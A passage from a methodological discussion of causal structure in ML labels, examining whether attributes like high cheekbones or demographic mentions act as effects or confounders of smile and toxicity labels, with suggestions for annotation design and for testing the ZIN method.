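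The answer also depends on what the label is. If it is the person's actual smile, raised cheeks are an effect of it. If it is an annotator's judgement based on the visible mouth, raised cheeks and the judgement are both effects of things in the image. Splitting by cheekbones is then harmless as long as $X_v$ includes everything the judgement depends on. But if the same person annotated both the smile and the cheekbones, a general impression of a cheerful face could be a hidden common cause of both annotations.

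Lin and colleagues could have separated these explanations by running ZIN once with only the attributes young, blond hair and eyeglasses, which a smile doesn't change, and once with only high cheekbones. A similar gain from the first three attributes would be much better evidence for the method. For new data, annotators can record age, hair and glasses from images with the mouth and cheeks covered, so that the smile can't influence their annotations.

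Kaur and colleagues mention online comments in which toxicity labels are spuriously correlated with certain demographic groups. An annotator who records which group a comment mentions will also see how hostile it is, and might be more inclined to record a group when the comment is an insult. Matching comments against a fixed list of group names avoids that influence. The list should leave out slurs, since a slur helps make a comment toxic and would make the side variable a direct cause of the label.
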